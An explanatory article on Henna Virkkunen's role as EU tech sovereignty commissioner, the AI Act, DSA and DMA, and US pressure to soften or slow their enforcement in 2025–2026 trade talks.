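# Henna Virkkunen on tech sovereignty and US pressure against EU AI rules

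## Virkkunen's office, the laws in dispute and the meaning of tech sovereignty

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician who has been executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy at the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), since 1 December 2024. She is in charge of the EU's rules for online platforms, digital markets and artificial intelligence (AI). The Trump administration wants the EU to loosen the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Virkkunen replies that the EU decides its own laws and that they are not part of trade talks, even under the threat of tariffs.

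She entered the Finnish parliament in 2007 for the centre-right National Coalition Party, held several ministerial posts between 2008 and 2014, and then sat in the European Parliament for ten years. Her official European Commission profile, *Henna Virkkunen*, lists the tasks of ensuring "rapid and effective enforcement actions" under the DSA and the DMA and building up European cloud computing, quantum technology and AI. These tasks are in tension because American companies are prominent among the firms she polices and are also the incumbents that any new European supplier would have to displace.

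### The three laws and who applies them

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk and covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Makers of high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents.

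The DSA, adopted in 2022, governs how online platforms and search engines handle illegal content, advertising and risks to users. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal material, tell users why their content was removed and label advertisements. The largest services must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create, such as risks to children or elections. A breach can cost them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

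The DMA, from the same year, is a competition law for "gatekeepers", the few companies whose app stores, search engines or operating systems other businesses can hardly avoid. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products, must let users install competing app stores, and needs consent before it combines personal data from different services. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or more for repeat offenders.

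Neither Virkkunen nor the Commission can change any of these laws alone. The Commission proposes laws and amendments, which the elected European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers then negotiate and adopt. The Commission may also withdraw a proposal that the other two institutions have not yet adopted. *Plenary round-up* (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026) describes a June 2026 session that dealt with both parts of the dispute with Washington. Parliament approved amendments that postpone parts of the AI Act, and it also approved two regulations that carry out the EU's tariff commitments to the United States.

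The Commission itself enforces the DMA, the DSA as it applies to the largest platforms, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most of the rest. The Commission decides whether to open a case, how fast to pursue it and how large a fine to impose. These decisions don't need a vote in Parliament, but the EU's courts can review them. Virkkunen shares the DMA work with Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner.

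Anyone who suspects a bargain with Washington would find hardly any trace of it in a slow investigation, whereas a rewritten law requires a published proposal and votes in two other institutions. It also matters who talks to the Americans about pending cases, and Virkkunen was to do so, according to *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026), a German news item based on Handelsblatt reporting.

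### Two senses of tech sovereignty

"Tech sovereignty", the phrase in Virkkunen's title, can mean the EU's right to set its own digital rules or its ability to supply or control the technology it depends on. The EU can have the first without the second. It has the legal power to regulate companies that trade on its territory, but Virkkunen says more than 80% of the digital goods, services and infrastructure it uses come from suppliers outside the Union.

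That figure comes from *Architects of Our Own Future*, a June 2026 article by Virkkunen that almost always uses "sovereignty" to mean capacity. She traces the dependence to decades of individually rational decisions, since buying was cheaper than building and adopting was faster than developing. Her goal is fairly modest. She wants a sovereign Union to manage its interdependence with others "without necessarily having to put an end to it", because ending it would sometimes cost too much. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* similarly defines sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies. In her article, Virkkunen names none of the three disputed laws and presents her programme as a move "from regulation to innovation".

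Her speech to the European Parliament on 16 June went further, at least according to a summary by the Hungarian news agency MTI, which Ancsy (2026) posted the same day in *Uniós biztos*. She said Europe must reach a point where its digital dependence ends and it can make independent decisions. Ending dependence is a bigger promise than managing it, though a paraphrase in another language is weak evidence that the policy has changed. She added that new AI models raise cybersecurity problems, so EU legislation must be able to guarantee the Union's digital sovereignty. This combines the two senses of sovereignty, because the EU would use its power to make law to gain control over technology.

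Virkkunen emphasises the EU's right to legislate when somebody complains about a law. That right does not depend on who owns Europe's data centres. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports an example from Web Summit Rio, a technology conference, in the same month. Asked about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Virkkunen said the AI Act already covers them and needs no update. Apple had held back its new Siri AI from the EU, and she called that "their own decision", since "nothing" in the DMA prevented its release there. She responds the same way to complaints from Washington.

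So Virkkunen talks about capacity when she is launching industrial policy, and describes the EU's rules as settled law when a company or government wants them changed. She often says that Europe must be able to make its own choices, which fits both positions. In the June article, she mainly means the choice of supplier.

### The June 2026 package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to pursue tech sovereignty in the sense of capacity. Its *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) announced two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy system. Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate both drafts.

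The Cloud and AI Development Act matters most to American suppliers. It would create four assurance levels for the cloud and AI services that public bodies buy. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, level 1 requires infrastructure located in the EU. Level 2 requires a provider to demonstrate independence from third countries, and level 3 adds criteria on European ownership, control and personnel. Level 4 requires full transparency and control over the supply chain, with no outside interference.

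An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt should meet level 1 easily. Level 2 looks much harder, because American law can require a US company to hand over data stored abroad. At level 3, the company would probably have to license its software to a European-owned operator, as Google already does with the French defence group Thales. Level 4 might rule out even that arrangement. Tolomia (2026) concluded in Quartz that the measures could bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from cloud contracts that cover sensitive government data.

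Virkkunen said in The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) that the strictest rules concern "not a very big part of our services", in critical fields such as defence. The Commission likewise promises to keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners" in its press release, reproduced in full in Europalov's *EU-strategi om europeisk teknologisuverenitet* (2026). But the draft goes beyond the four levels. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), it would encourage public buyers to consider whether a provider adds value to the EU market, for instance by designing parts of its software or hardware there. The Commission could later require some highly critical sectors to assess and reduce their dependence.

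This is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's insistence in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty package* that sovereignty "does not mean protectionism". A defence ministry has an obvious security reason to keep its data away from foreign courts. Preferring software because it was designed in Europe is harder to justify on security grounds, and is ordinary industrial policy. Virkkunen partly concedes this elsewhere. Euronews (2026) reported in May that she wants to use public procurement to build up European technology companies. Some members of Parliament think the package is too timid in this respect. AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* quotes Alexandra Geese, a Green member, who complained that it lacks clear guidelines for European solutions in public tenders.

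Chip suppliers face milder measures. The Chips Act 2.0 would speed up permits, support strategic projects and connect European chipmakers with buyers such as data centres. American chip designers would face more competition, but not for some years. In the meantime they may well sell more in Europe, because the Commission also wants to triple data-centre capacity and concedes that Europe still relies heavily on other countries for chip design and advanced production. Virkkunen's article gives 2030 as the date for the tripling, while the press release gives five to seven years, which would mean 2031 at the earliest.

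The open-source strategy bears more directly on dependence, because a public body that runs open-source software on its own machines can keep running it whatever a foreign supplier decides. In her remarks on the package, Virkkunen contrasted this with the roughly €264 billion a year that Europe spends on non-EU proprietary digital products and services.

### The warning about American AI

Virkkunen had warned about dependence for months before it caused any trouble with AI models. On 31 March she told reporters in Lille that strong dependencies can be "weaponised against us". The Star's *EU digital chief warns of 'weaponised' reliance on foreign tech* (2026) reports the remark in the context of both a possible ban on Chinese telecoms equipment and American pressure on EU digital rules. On 11 June, in Rio, she spoke more specifically about the risk of relying too heavily on American companies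 in cybersecurity and defence, according to Arab News' *EU tech chief warns of reliance on US companies* (2026).

The next day, the US government cut off global access to the most powerful models of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Virkkunen's first response was conciliatory. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026) reported a 15 June post in which she called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also asked for cooperation on powerful models.

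By July, Virkkunen had taken a harder line in an interview with the Financial Times. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered the interview on 21 July in *В ЕС заявили о риске отключения Европы от американского ИИ* (2026), under a headline about the risk of Europe being disconnected from American AI. Her quoted remarks are more general than the headline. She warns that governments able to shut other countries out of AI models can use that power in their own interests, and she wants Europe not to depend on third countries for such critical technology. The agency mentions the United States in its paraphrase, where she treats the limits on Anthropic's models as proof that access can serve as a geopolitical tool. RIA Novosti has reasons to play up a quarrel between Europe and America, but the substance fits what she had said in Lille. It also reported that the Commission was negotiating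 with Washington to keep access to the strongest models while planning to invest more in European ones.

### Does the right to regulate depend on capacity?

The two senses of sovereignty are connected because EU law restrains an American company only if the Commission is willing to enforce it. The United States may retaliate against enforcement with tariffs or by restricting services that European ministries and hospitals use every day. A bloc without substitutes to absorb the loss will hesitate to fine companies, even when its laws allow it.

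In its resolution *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026), adopted in January 2026 by 471 votes to 68, the European Parliament said that the growing power of non-European companies limits Europe's control over its digital economy, society and democracy. According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the EU could lose both its technological autonomy and its regulatory influence if it loosened its rules in the hope of catching up.

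AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, cites two cases in its report on the June debate: the cut-off of Anthropic's models and the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. Neither was a punishment for an EU digital rule. The order on Anthropic was based on national security and applied far beyond Europe. The sanctions are a closer parallel, because Washington was penalising officials in The Hague for decisions it disliked, and American companies may not serve people under such sanctions. Both cases show that the United States can cut off access to American technology, but not that it would do so over a DSA fine, when doing so would also do its own exporters some harm.

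Virkkunen's term ends in 2029, and most of the new data centres and chip plants will come later. So even if the argument is right, she has to enforce the three laws while the dependence lasts.

Sovereignty measures may make that period more dangerous. Daily Sabah wrote in *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) that the June package risked "further irking the United States". The US administration already regards EU rules as discriminatory and is unlikely to welcome a test of European ownership. Europe could therefore provoke the retaliation years before it has the substitutes. Euronews noted that EU governments and businesses also disagree about how open to remain to companies from allied countries. In June, Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior civil servant for digital policy, tried to calm the Americans. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *EU tech head pitches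 digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* that Viola argued for trusted cooperation and warned that American limits on frontier models, the most advanced ones, could harden Europe's stance.

The objection is persuasive as advice about pace and tone, but less so as an argument for doing nothing, because the order on Anthropic also affected countries that had not proposed a sovereignty package.

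Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and Virkkunen's superior, raised a different doubt in September 2026, when she told Parliament that Europeans need not "develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". Von der Leyen's position also differs from Virkkunen's call in July for Europe to speed up work on its own models.

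Von der Leyen may be right about value, since factories and hospitals can gain a great deal from a model that someone else paid to build. But Virkkunen's worry in July was about access, and a hospital that relies more on an American model loses more if Washington withdraws it. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, took a middle position, telling Soares and Jahangir that Europe can skip the race to build the largest models if it keeps enough expertise in models and hardware to sustain its advantages in applied AI. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe was less hopeful, and said that the EU had changed its language on sovereignty without effectively reducing its dependencies.

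## What Virkkunen has ruled out in trade talks with the United States

In April 2025, soon after Donald Trump paused some of his new tariffs, Virkkunen ruled out changing the EU's digital rules in exchange for a trade deal. "We are very committed to our rules when it comes to the digital world," she told the Guardian and other European newspapers. According to Republic World's *EU Refuses to Soften Tech Rules for Trade Deal with Trump* (2025), she held to this even if it complicated the negotiations. But she said in the same interview that she was considering adjustments to the AI Act to help small businesses and innovation, according to Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal*.

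She was more specific in early July 2025, when Trump was threatening a 50% tariff on all EU exports unless the two sides reached a deal by 9 July. She told Politico that the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", a remark that also appears in the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. The phrase "from our side" describes what the EU was willing to offer and leaves open what the Americans were asking for.

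### Five things the EU could trade

A government that dislikes a foreign law can ask for new wording. It can also ask the regulator to enforce the existing law more gently or slowly, or to soften the guidance and technical standards that tell companies how to comply. It can seek a promise that a future law or tax will never be introduced. Or it can ask for a standing forum, which requires no concessions from the other side at first but gives the complaining government a regular occasion to make the other requests.

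Virkkunen's two interviews cover the wording of the laws. She addressed enforcement in a post on X, writing, "I will keep enforcing them, for our kids, citizens and businesses" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *EU pledges to stick to tech rules amid Trump pressure*).

The Commission's press service was more precise. In June 2025, newspapers reported on a draft American trade text that touched on the digital rules. Speculation grew again on 27 June, when US-Canada trade talks broke down over a Canadian digital tax and Trump accused Ottawa of copying the EU. Three days later, the spokesperson Thomas Regnier said of the DMA and the DSA that "the legislations will not be changed" (Foo and Meijer, 2025, *EU tech rules not included in U.S. trade talks, EU Commission says*). The same day, the Commission said it would not "adjust the implementation" of its laws to suit other countries (Stieffatre, *Under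 pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*).

None of these statements mentions guidance, future laws or a forum. Ribera, the competition commissioner, had just told Handelsblatt that she favoured a dialogue with companies and "the political forces involved" if regulation caused problems. The Commission could also keep Virkkunen's word on enforcement while taking three years over an investigation and imposing only a token penalty.

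### The trade deal of summer 2025

The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, listed the biggest American demands as an end to digital services taxes, the removal of the DMA, and weaker versions of the DSA and the AI Act.

Trump and von der Leyen agreed the outline of a trade deal in Scotland on 27 July. The United States would put a 15% tariff on most EU goods, and the EU would drop its tariffs on most American industrial goods. The next day, a senior EU official said there was "absolutely no commitment on digital regulation, nor on digital taxes" (Haeck, Pollet and colleagues, 2025, *Vague trade deal allows new US attacks on EU tech rules*). On 29 July, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the EU's "attack on our tech companies" was "going to be on the table".

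The two sides took more than three weeks to put the deal in writing. EU officials told the Financial Times that one reason was a disagreement over the phrase "non-tariff barriers", which Washington took to include the digital rules (summarised in Reuters, *EU push to protect digital rules holds up trade statement with US*, 2025).

The resulting *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which the European Commission published on 21 August, mentions none of the three laws. In its digital clause, both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU "confirms that it will not adopt or maintain network usage fees". Both sides also promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. In a separate clause, they commit to work together to "reduce or eliminate non-tariff barriers" in general.

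The word "unjustified" lets each government read the clause as it likes. Brussels can argue that a competition law that applies to every large platform is justified. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, claimed in December that the deal contains "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025), but the published statement has no such language.

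PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) called the omission of the DSA and the DMA a win for the EU, at least for now. The win looks bigger because the Commission kept these digital laws out of the joint statement while offering changes to other European laws. The EU promised to propose changes to its corporate due diligence directive, including the rules on civil liability and climate obligations. It also promised more flexibility on its carbon border levy and said it would address American concerns about its deforestation law.

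The digital laws stayed out of the trade talks because the Commission chose to protect them, and it could choose differently. Commissioners often say that democratically adopted rules are not a matter for trade negotiators, but the comparison with the due diligence directive weakens that argument, because the directive was democratically adopted too.

#### Network fees

About a day later, an announcement about network fees contradicted the claim of "absolutely no commitment on digital regulation". Large platforms such as Netflix and YouTube would pay these fees to telecom operators for the traffic they generate. Late on the Monday after the deal, the White House announced that the EU would not introduce them. On Tuesday the Commission's trade spokesperson, Olof Gill, confirmed this to reporters but insisted that it "doesn't impinge on our rules or regulatory space".

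Gill had a point that the commitment required little of the EU. The Commission had shelved the idea some time earlier, as Haeck and colleagues note, and no existing law had to change. But it is still a commitment on digital regulation, because the Commission was preparing a new telecoms law at the time and told a foreign government what that law would not contain. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, asked what would stop Trump "from coming after our legislation next".

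Elsewhere in the joint statement, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the United States. Neither promise affects the disputed laws. The chip purchases would add to the dependence that Virkkunen's industrial policy is supposed to reduce. The security requirements come closer to a concession on rules, although their purpose is to keep technology from leaking to third countries. On technical standards, the two sides agreed only to encourage cooperation between their standards bodies in "key sectors of mutual interest", and the clause does not mention AI.

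#### Raised or negotiated?

Petra Steger and Mary Khan, members of the European Parliament, objected that Virkkunen had denied, in a written answer in August 2025, what the Americans had clearly raised in the talks.

People involved in the trade talks said the United States had pressed for changes to the EU's digital rules, according to The Irish Times' *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025). But Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on the day of the joint statement that the laws had been "kept out of the trade talks" (Brussels Signal, 2025).

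The two accounts are compatible if "part of the talks" means something the EU was prepared to bargain with, since the EU could discuss its digital rules without bargaining over them. On that reading, Virkkunen's July statement, with its qualifier "from our side", holds up well. Šefčovič's version does not, because European officials spent part of August negotiating with American ones over whether a clause on trade barriers would cover the digital rules, even though they did so to protect those rules. The Commission's position would have been easier to defend if it had said that Washington asked and Brussels refused.

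### Steel in return for gentler enforcement

The deal left out steel and aluminium, on which the United States had charged a 50% tariff since June 2025. In the joint statement, the two sides said only that they intended to consider cooperating, possibly through quotas that would let in a fixed volume of European metal at a lower rate.

On 24 November 2025, after meeting EU ministers in Brussels, Lutnick said that the Europeans should find a "balanced approach that works for us" on digital rules, and that Washington would then "handle the steel and aluminium issues", according to Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*. By Corlin's account, Lutnick did not ask the EU to repeal anything. Greer complained on the same visit that enforcement was "quite aggressive at times". Both men met Virkkunen, who stressed the importance of the DMA and the DSA in a statement afterwards.

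Ribera replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Three weeks later, Šefčovič pointed out that Europeans had adopted the rules democratically, as Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reported. He added, "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty," by which he meant the right to legislate.

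These are good answers to a demand for new laws. Bloomberg described Lutnick's offer as a trade for "rolling back" the rules, so Ribera may have understood it that way. But if Lutnick was asking for softer enforcement, as Corlin reports, neither commissioner rejected that request.

In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held off on fining Google while it waited for Washington to announce a cut in car tariffs. The Hill, citing Reuters, attributed the delay to questions from Trade Commissioner Šefčovič. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion within days, so the company gained very little from the delay. The case also fell under general competition law, which is Ribera's field and not Virkkunen's. Still, Šefčovič had intervened in the timing of a penalty against an American company, and the public learned of it only through a leak.

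Trump responded to that fine by threatening an investigation under Section 301, which allows the US to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. His administration renewed the threat in December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the administration was preparing a case, and Greer's office named European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the software maker SAP and the French AI developer Mistral.

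### The digital dialogue

On 1 April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was discussing a dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets. Regnier said the aim was "to clarify misunderstandings" and to cooperate on shared problems, and he repeated that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to AFP's *EU, US to tackle digital frictions through talks*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was in Brussels that day and wanted to resolve "ongoing issues" with the DMA. He called "recurrent, punitive fines on US companies" the biggest source of friction in the economic relationship.

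Greer said the same month that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The remark is quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the DMA changed. Šefčovič told Corlin and Tadeo (2026), in *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk." He added that the Americans did not seem to want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on specific issues.

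That may explain why it is hard to tell when the dialogue began. On 19 May, the technology industry's Brussels association, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), was still calling for its launch, with "strong industry participation". By the end of July, ITIF described it as "recently established".

*Europe's digital laws are not bargaining chips* (2026), published by the digital rights network EDRi the day after the announcement, urged the Commission to drop the plan. It argued that companies under investigation already have plenty of legal opportunities to put their case, and that a private channel between governments would add political pressure out of public view. Green members of Parliament shared EDRi's concern that the dialogue would give Washington a way to influence enforcement. The Commission's reply was the one Regnier had given, that the dialogue clarifies misunderstandings and does not change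 the legislation.

The reply is accurate about the legislation, but EDRi was worried about enforcement. Helberg showed no sign of misunderstanding the DMA; he knew that it leads to fines and objected to them. If Virkkunen leads the talks on pending cases, as *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* reported she would, she will be discussing them with the government that wants them dropped. This would not contradict her earlier statements, since she never ruled out any forum. Whether it does any harm depends on what the Commission then decides.

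### The Google fine and Trump's response

The first large test came on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Of this, €460 million was for ranking Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results above competitors' results, and €430 million was for stopping app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside the Google Play store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. "We will not hesitate to use our tools," Virkkunen said.

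The US administration reacted angrily and spoke of "extortion", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer also attacked two other recent DMA measures, on Google's Android system and search service, as forced technology transfer. He said he was trying to settle the dispute through dialogue, "but a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire."

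This is roughly what EDRi had predicted Washington would want. Under a ceasefire, the Commission would stop issuing decisions against American companies during the talks. The fine showed that the Commission had not agreed to one.

It is harder to tell whether the talks reduced or delayed the fine. The Commission opened the investigations in March 2024, sent Google its preliminary findings a year later, and took another sixteen months to decide. Under the DMA, it should try to finish such cases within twelve months of opening them. The tariff negotiations, the trade deal and the first months of the dialogue all fell within the extra time. But Google also contested the findings and began testing changes to its search results in that time, which would slow down any regulator. The fine is a small fraction of the legal maximum, but the Commission called it proportionate to the gravity and duration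 of the breaches. Lutnick had asked for balance, and though he probably meant something different, Ribera described the decision as "decisive yet balanced".

A Reuters report carried by Euronext added that more fines were unlikely because of a "constructive dialogue". The phrase matches the Commission's description of its contacts with Google, which had offered changes to both services. Regulators often settle cases this way, and Virkkunen had said in April 2025 that enforcement aims at compliance more than at large penalties. An autumn without new fines for Google would therefore prove little about American influence, because Google could also avoid further fines by complying.

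DW (2026) reported that on 24 July Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation into the EU's penalties on American technology companies, citing the Google fine among others. An investigation would take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, and EU officials hoped to settle the matter through talks. ITIF had argued in June for an investigation as a fallback if the dialogue failed. In *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026), it urged Washington to use the threat within the dialogue to stop the EU from calculating fines based on a company's global turnover. That change would require amending the DMA, which Virkkunen has ruled out.

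### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The United States renewed its steel demand in October, warning that it would not lower tariffs on EU steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on 22 October. Two people told Politico that the Commission had passed the warning on to national governments. The Commission declined to comment. The demand was narrower than the 2025 list and did not mention repealing the DMA or rewriting the AI Act. By passing on the warning, the Commission let governments with large steel industries know that its refusal was keeping the tariffs from being lowered.

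Trump's digital investigation is separate from the Section 301 tariffs that Washington proposed on 25 November. Jones (2026), in *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries*, explains that those tariffs came out of an inquiry into "excess capacity", the charge that other countries produce too much and undercut American firms. The administration opened that inquiry in March, along with one on forced labour, to replace tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down in February, and hoped to complete the hearings and other steps by January. No notice formally opening the digital case had come to light by early December, more than four months after Trump announced it.

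Changing the DMA would not address a complaint about overproduction, but the excess capacity tariffs still matter to Virkkunen. A government facing several tariffs at once may look for something to offer, and the Americans have said what they want. The Commission first responded by rejecting the charge of overproduction and insisting on the 15% ceiling from the 2025 deal, according to HuffPost Greece. Parliament had secured safeguards in case the United States broke the deal.

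Virkkunen took a conciliatory tone on 2 September, playing down the gap between European and American regulation in AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). Even so, US duties on steel and aluminium still reached 50% on 1 December, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026), and Trump was threatening further tariffs on EU goods.

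## The American charges of discrimination, censorship and overregulation, and her answers

American officials say EU digital law should be loosened because it discriminates against American companies, censors speech and holds back AI. Virkkunen has a standard reply to each charge, and some of her replies are much better than others.

### Discrimination

Trump and Greer regularly make this charge, and members of Congress have repeated it. In early 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, complained to Virkkunen and Ribera that the DMA targets US companies, according to *Commissioner Virkkunen to meet critics of EU tech rules on US trip* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA that April. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, accused it of "attempting to handicap successful American businesses" while Chinese and European companies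 operated under different standards.

The discrimination charge rests on the size thresholds above which the heaviest duties apply. Most of the companies above them are American, while their European rivals are mostly smaller and avoid the cost of complying. The argument is that a law can therefore work as a non-tariff barrier without mentioning nationality.

Virkkunen told the news agency AFP in May 2025 that the rules are the same for European, Asian and American companies, "so they are not trade barriers" (eNCA's *EU tech chief urges US cooperation as key decisions near*).

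The thresholds are neutrally worded. The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The DMA sets the same user threshold, plus 10,000 business users a year and either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

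The DMA's gatekeeper rules apply almost only to American companies. By the end of 2025 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are American, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is Chinese. Booking runs its main website from Amsterdam but has an American parent company. The DSA's list is more mixed. American groups then owned about two thirds of its two dozen services, and the others included the German clothes shop Zalando, TikTok, AliExpress, Temu, Shein and several pornography sites.

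Equal wording is not enough to prove Virkkunen's conclusion that the EU's rules do not discriminate. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, formally identical treatment can still count as discrimination if it changes competition in favour of domestic suppliers. So it matters whether the EU treats similar companies alike.

The DSA seems to treat European and American companies alike. Zalando went to court to get off the list of very large online platforms and lost in September 2025, and Amazon lost a similar case two months later. Kaplan's complaint about Chinese companies is also weak under the DSA. At the European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 26/08/2025* (2025), Regnier pointed out that the last three DSA enforcement decisions had concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok. But none of the three was a fine, and the fines that the Commission imposed under the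 DSA and the DMA in 2025 all went to American companies: Apple, Meta and X.

The discrimination charge is stronger against the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times in 2021 that it should concentrate on the five biggest American companies and should not add a European one just to please Washington. The law also benefits some European companies. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, a restriction that the Swedish company Spotify had fought for years.

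But as Echikson (2026) notes in *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff*, American developers such as Epic Games wanted the same freedom, and a US federal judge ordered Apple to drop all its fees on such sales. Apple has taken that case to the Supreme Court. An American court objected to the same conduct, so protectionism is a poor explanation for the European fine. The DMA's burden falls on American companies because they own the dominant app stores and search engines, though EU lawmakers knew that when they set the thresholds.

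### Censorship

Brendan Carr, who chairs the US Federal Communications Commission, has called the DSA "an attack on free speech", but Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, has done the most to build a case against it. He wrote to Virkkunen in January 2025, and she replied on 18 February. Eight days later his committee sent subpoenas to companies including Meta, X and TikTok. Virkkunen travelled to Washington in May. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings* announced meetings there with Jordan, Carr and Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Jordan visited her in Brussels in late July and said afterwards that "nothing we heard in Europe eased our concerns", according to his committee's *Chairman Jim Jordan Leads Delegation on Free Speech in Europe* (2025).

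Staff of the House Judiciary Committee (2025) set out the case against the DSA in a July 2025 report and a February 2026 sequel. They mainly claim that the DSA pushes platforms to suppress lawful political speech, and that European demands also change what Americans can read because platforms apply one set of content rules worldwide.

Virkkunen answered publicly on 1 September 2025, two days before Jordan held a hearing on the subject. In a letter quoted in LaPresse's *Digital EU at US Congress our sovereign rules we will enforce them* (2025), she wrote that the DSA applies "exclusively within the European Union" and has no jurisdiction in the United States. In her accompanying post, she said that the DSA fully protects freedom of expression. Daily Sabah reported that she also objected to Jordan's inviting her predecessor, Thierry Breton, to appear at the hearing. Breton declined the invitation.

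Virkkunen is right about jurisdiction, but that doesn't answer the second claim, which is about what companies do in practice. A platform may find it cheaper to change its rules everywhere than to run a separate European version. The EU isn't ordering platforms to do this and can't forbid it.

Jordan had written that the DSA requires platforms to have systematic processes for removing misleading content even when it is legal. European fact-checkers rejected this in EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan's statement about DSA*. Husovec reports in *Open Letters by Academics on DSA and Censorship* that more than 30 academics sent Jordan and Virkkunen a letter disputing the committee's account. The DSA's preamble does mention legal but misleading content when it describes the risks that the largest platforms must reduce. But platforms can reduce such risks by labelling posts or changing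 how they rank them, and no article of the DSA orders them to delete lawful posts.

Virkkunen overstated her case in the February letter when she wrote that the DSA "does not regulate speech", because a law on how platforms must handle illegal posts regulates speech to some degree. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, called the letter "evasive and deceptive" (Turley (2025), in *Content Agnostic*).

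Regnier instead used figures, saying that platforms take more than 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU on their own initiative and under their own terms. That does little to answer Jordan, who suspects that fear of fines shapes those terms. Regnier made a better point two days later. The DSA lets EU users challenge removals, and he told reporters that 35% of the TikTok and Meta removals they contested in the second half of 2024 proved unjustified, so the platforms restored the content (European Commission).

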